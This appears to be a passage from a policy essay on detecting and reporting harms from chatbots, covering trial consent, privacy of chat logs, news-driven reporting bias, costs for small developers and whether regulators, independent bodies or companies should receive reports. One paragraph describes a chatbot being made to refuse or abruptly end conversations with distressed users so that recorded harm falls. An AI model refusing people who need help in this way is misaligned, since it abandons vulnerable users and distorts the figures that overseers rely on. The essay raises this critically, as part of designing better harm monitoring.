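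A chatbot trial has stricter ethical limits than an ordinary product test. In 2012 Facebook altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's news feeds, and the published results caused an outcry because those people hadn't knowingly agreed to take part. A chatbot trial should ask for consent, keep the same crisis safeguards in both groups and never make a model more harmful on purpose. An independent board should be able to see the results early and stop the trial. Excluding minors and people in crisis would protect them from the experiment, but the company would then know less about the people most at risk and would have to rely on simulations, reports and careful observation after release to learn about them.

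### Objections to monitoring

Much of the system could work without anyone monitoring intimate conversations, which people may object to. A reporting ratio can be calculated from counts alone, and users can decide for themselves whether to send a report. Family reports are harder to defend, because a wife might upload her husband's private chats without asking him. The system could accept her own account of what happened but seek his permission before anyone opened his logs. Assessors should generally accept a refusal, even though they would lose their best evidence.

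False alarms matter less here than when software flags an individual, because a mistaken signal about a model wastes a few weeks of some investigators' time rather than leading a healthy person to think she may be ill. A mistaken public warning is more serious because it could frighten people away from something that helps them, which is a reason to check a signal before publicising it.

News coverage will also distort the reports. All 71 articles that Chung and colleagues analysed appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. Among the 61 with complete information, 35 concerned a suicide and only one cited police or medical documents. After a burst of coverage, assessors could separately examine cases recorded before the story broke. Random surveys would be less affected, and in a randomised trial both groups would see the same news.

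A company can reduce its recorded harm by making its chatbot less willing to talk to distressed people, because they would leave and its figures would not include what happened to them next. The definition of an adverse event should therefore include a chatbot refusing or abruptly ending a conversation with someone who needed help. Follow-up surveys should cover what people gained as well as what went wrong. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that a full analysis must subtract any harm that AI prevents.

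Small developers may struggle to afford all this. A company with 10,000 users will almost never find a rare harm in its own data, so requiring it to run a large trial would be pointless. Many small companies build on a larger developer's model. They could use a standard form, record which model was running and pass reports on so that someone could pool data from many apps. They should still have to report severe events, because a small companion app may attract particularly lonely or vulnerable people.

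### Who should receive the reports?

Critics also worry that companies would be evaluating their own products. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a company running its own monitoring system could ignore the results or keep them secret. But other possible recipients of the reports have different weaknesses, and the company has the logs, knows when it changed the model and can fix a problem the same day.

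| Recipient | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can demand data and order changes | Fear of punishment may discourage honest reports |
| Independent body | People may report mistakes more openly | Needs funding and companies' cooperation |
| Company alone | Has the data and can act at once | Can ignore or conceal what it finds |

Aviation provides the strongest case for an independent body. America's aviation regulator had NASA, which has no power over airlines, run a confidential reporting scheme. The scheme has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. But a similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines did, because developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Funding is also a problem. Dai and colleagues note that many outside auditing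 projects depend on grants and disappear.

Compulsory reporting can change companies' behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study in which requiring firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1%. But they find that a single reporting system rarely works both for punishing companies and for learning from their mistakes, because people are less candid when a report could lead to a fine.

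It makes sense for companies to report severe events to a regulator and for an independent body to collect near misses and milder harms from users, families, clinicians and employees. Companies would also count their users and run the trials, and outside auditors would check both. The regulator should penalise companies for failing to look for harm or for hiding it, not for the number of cases they report, because judging them by case counts would make the company that searched hardest look the most dangerous.
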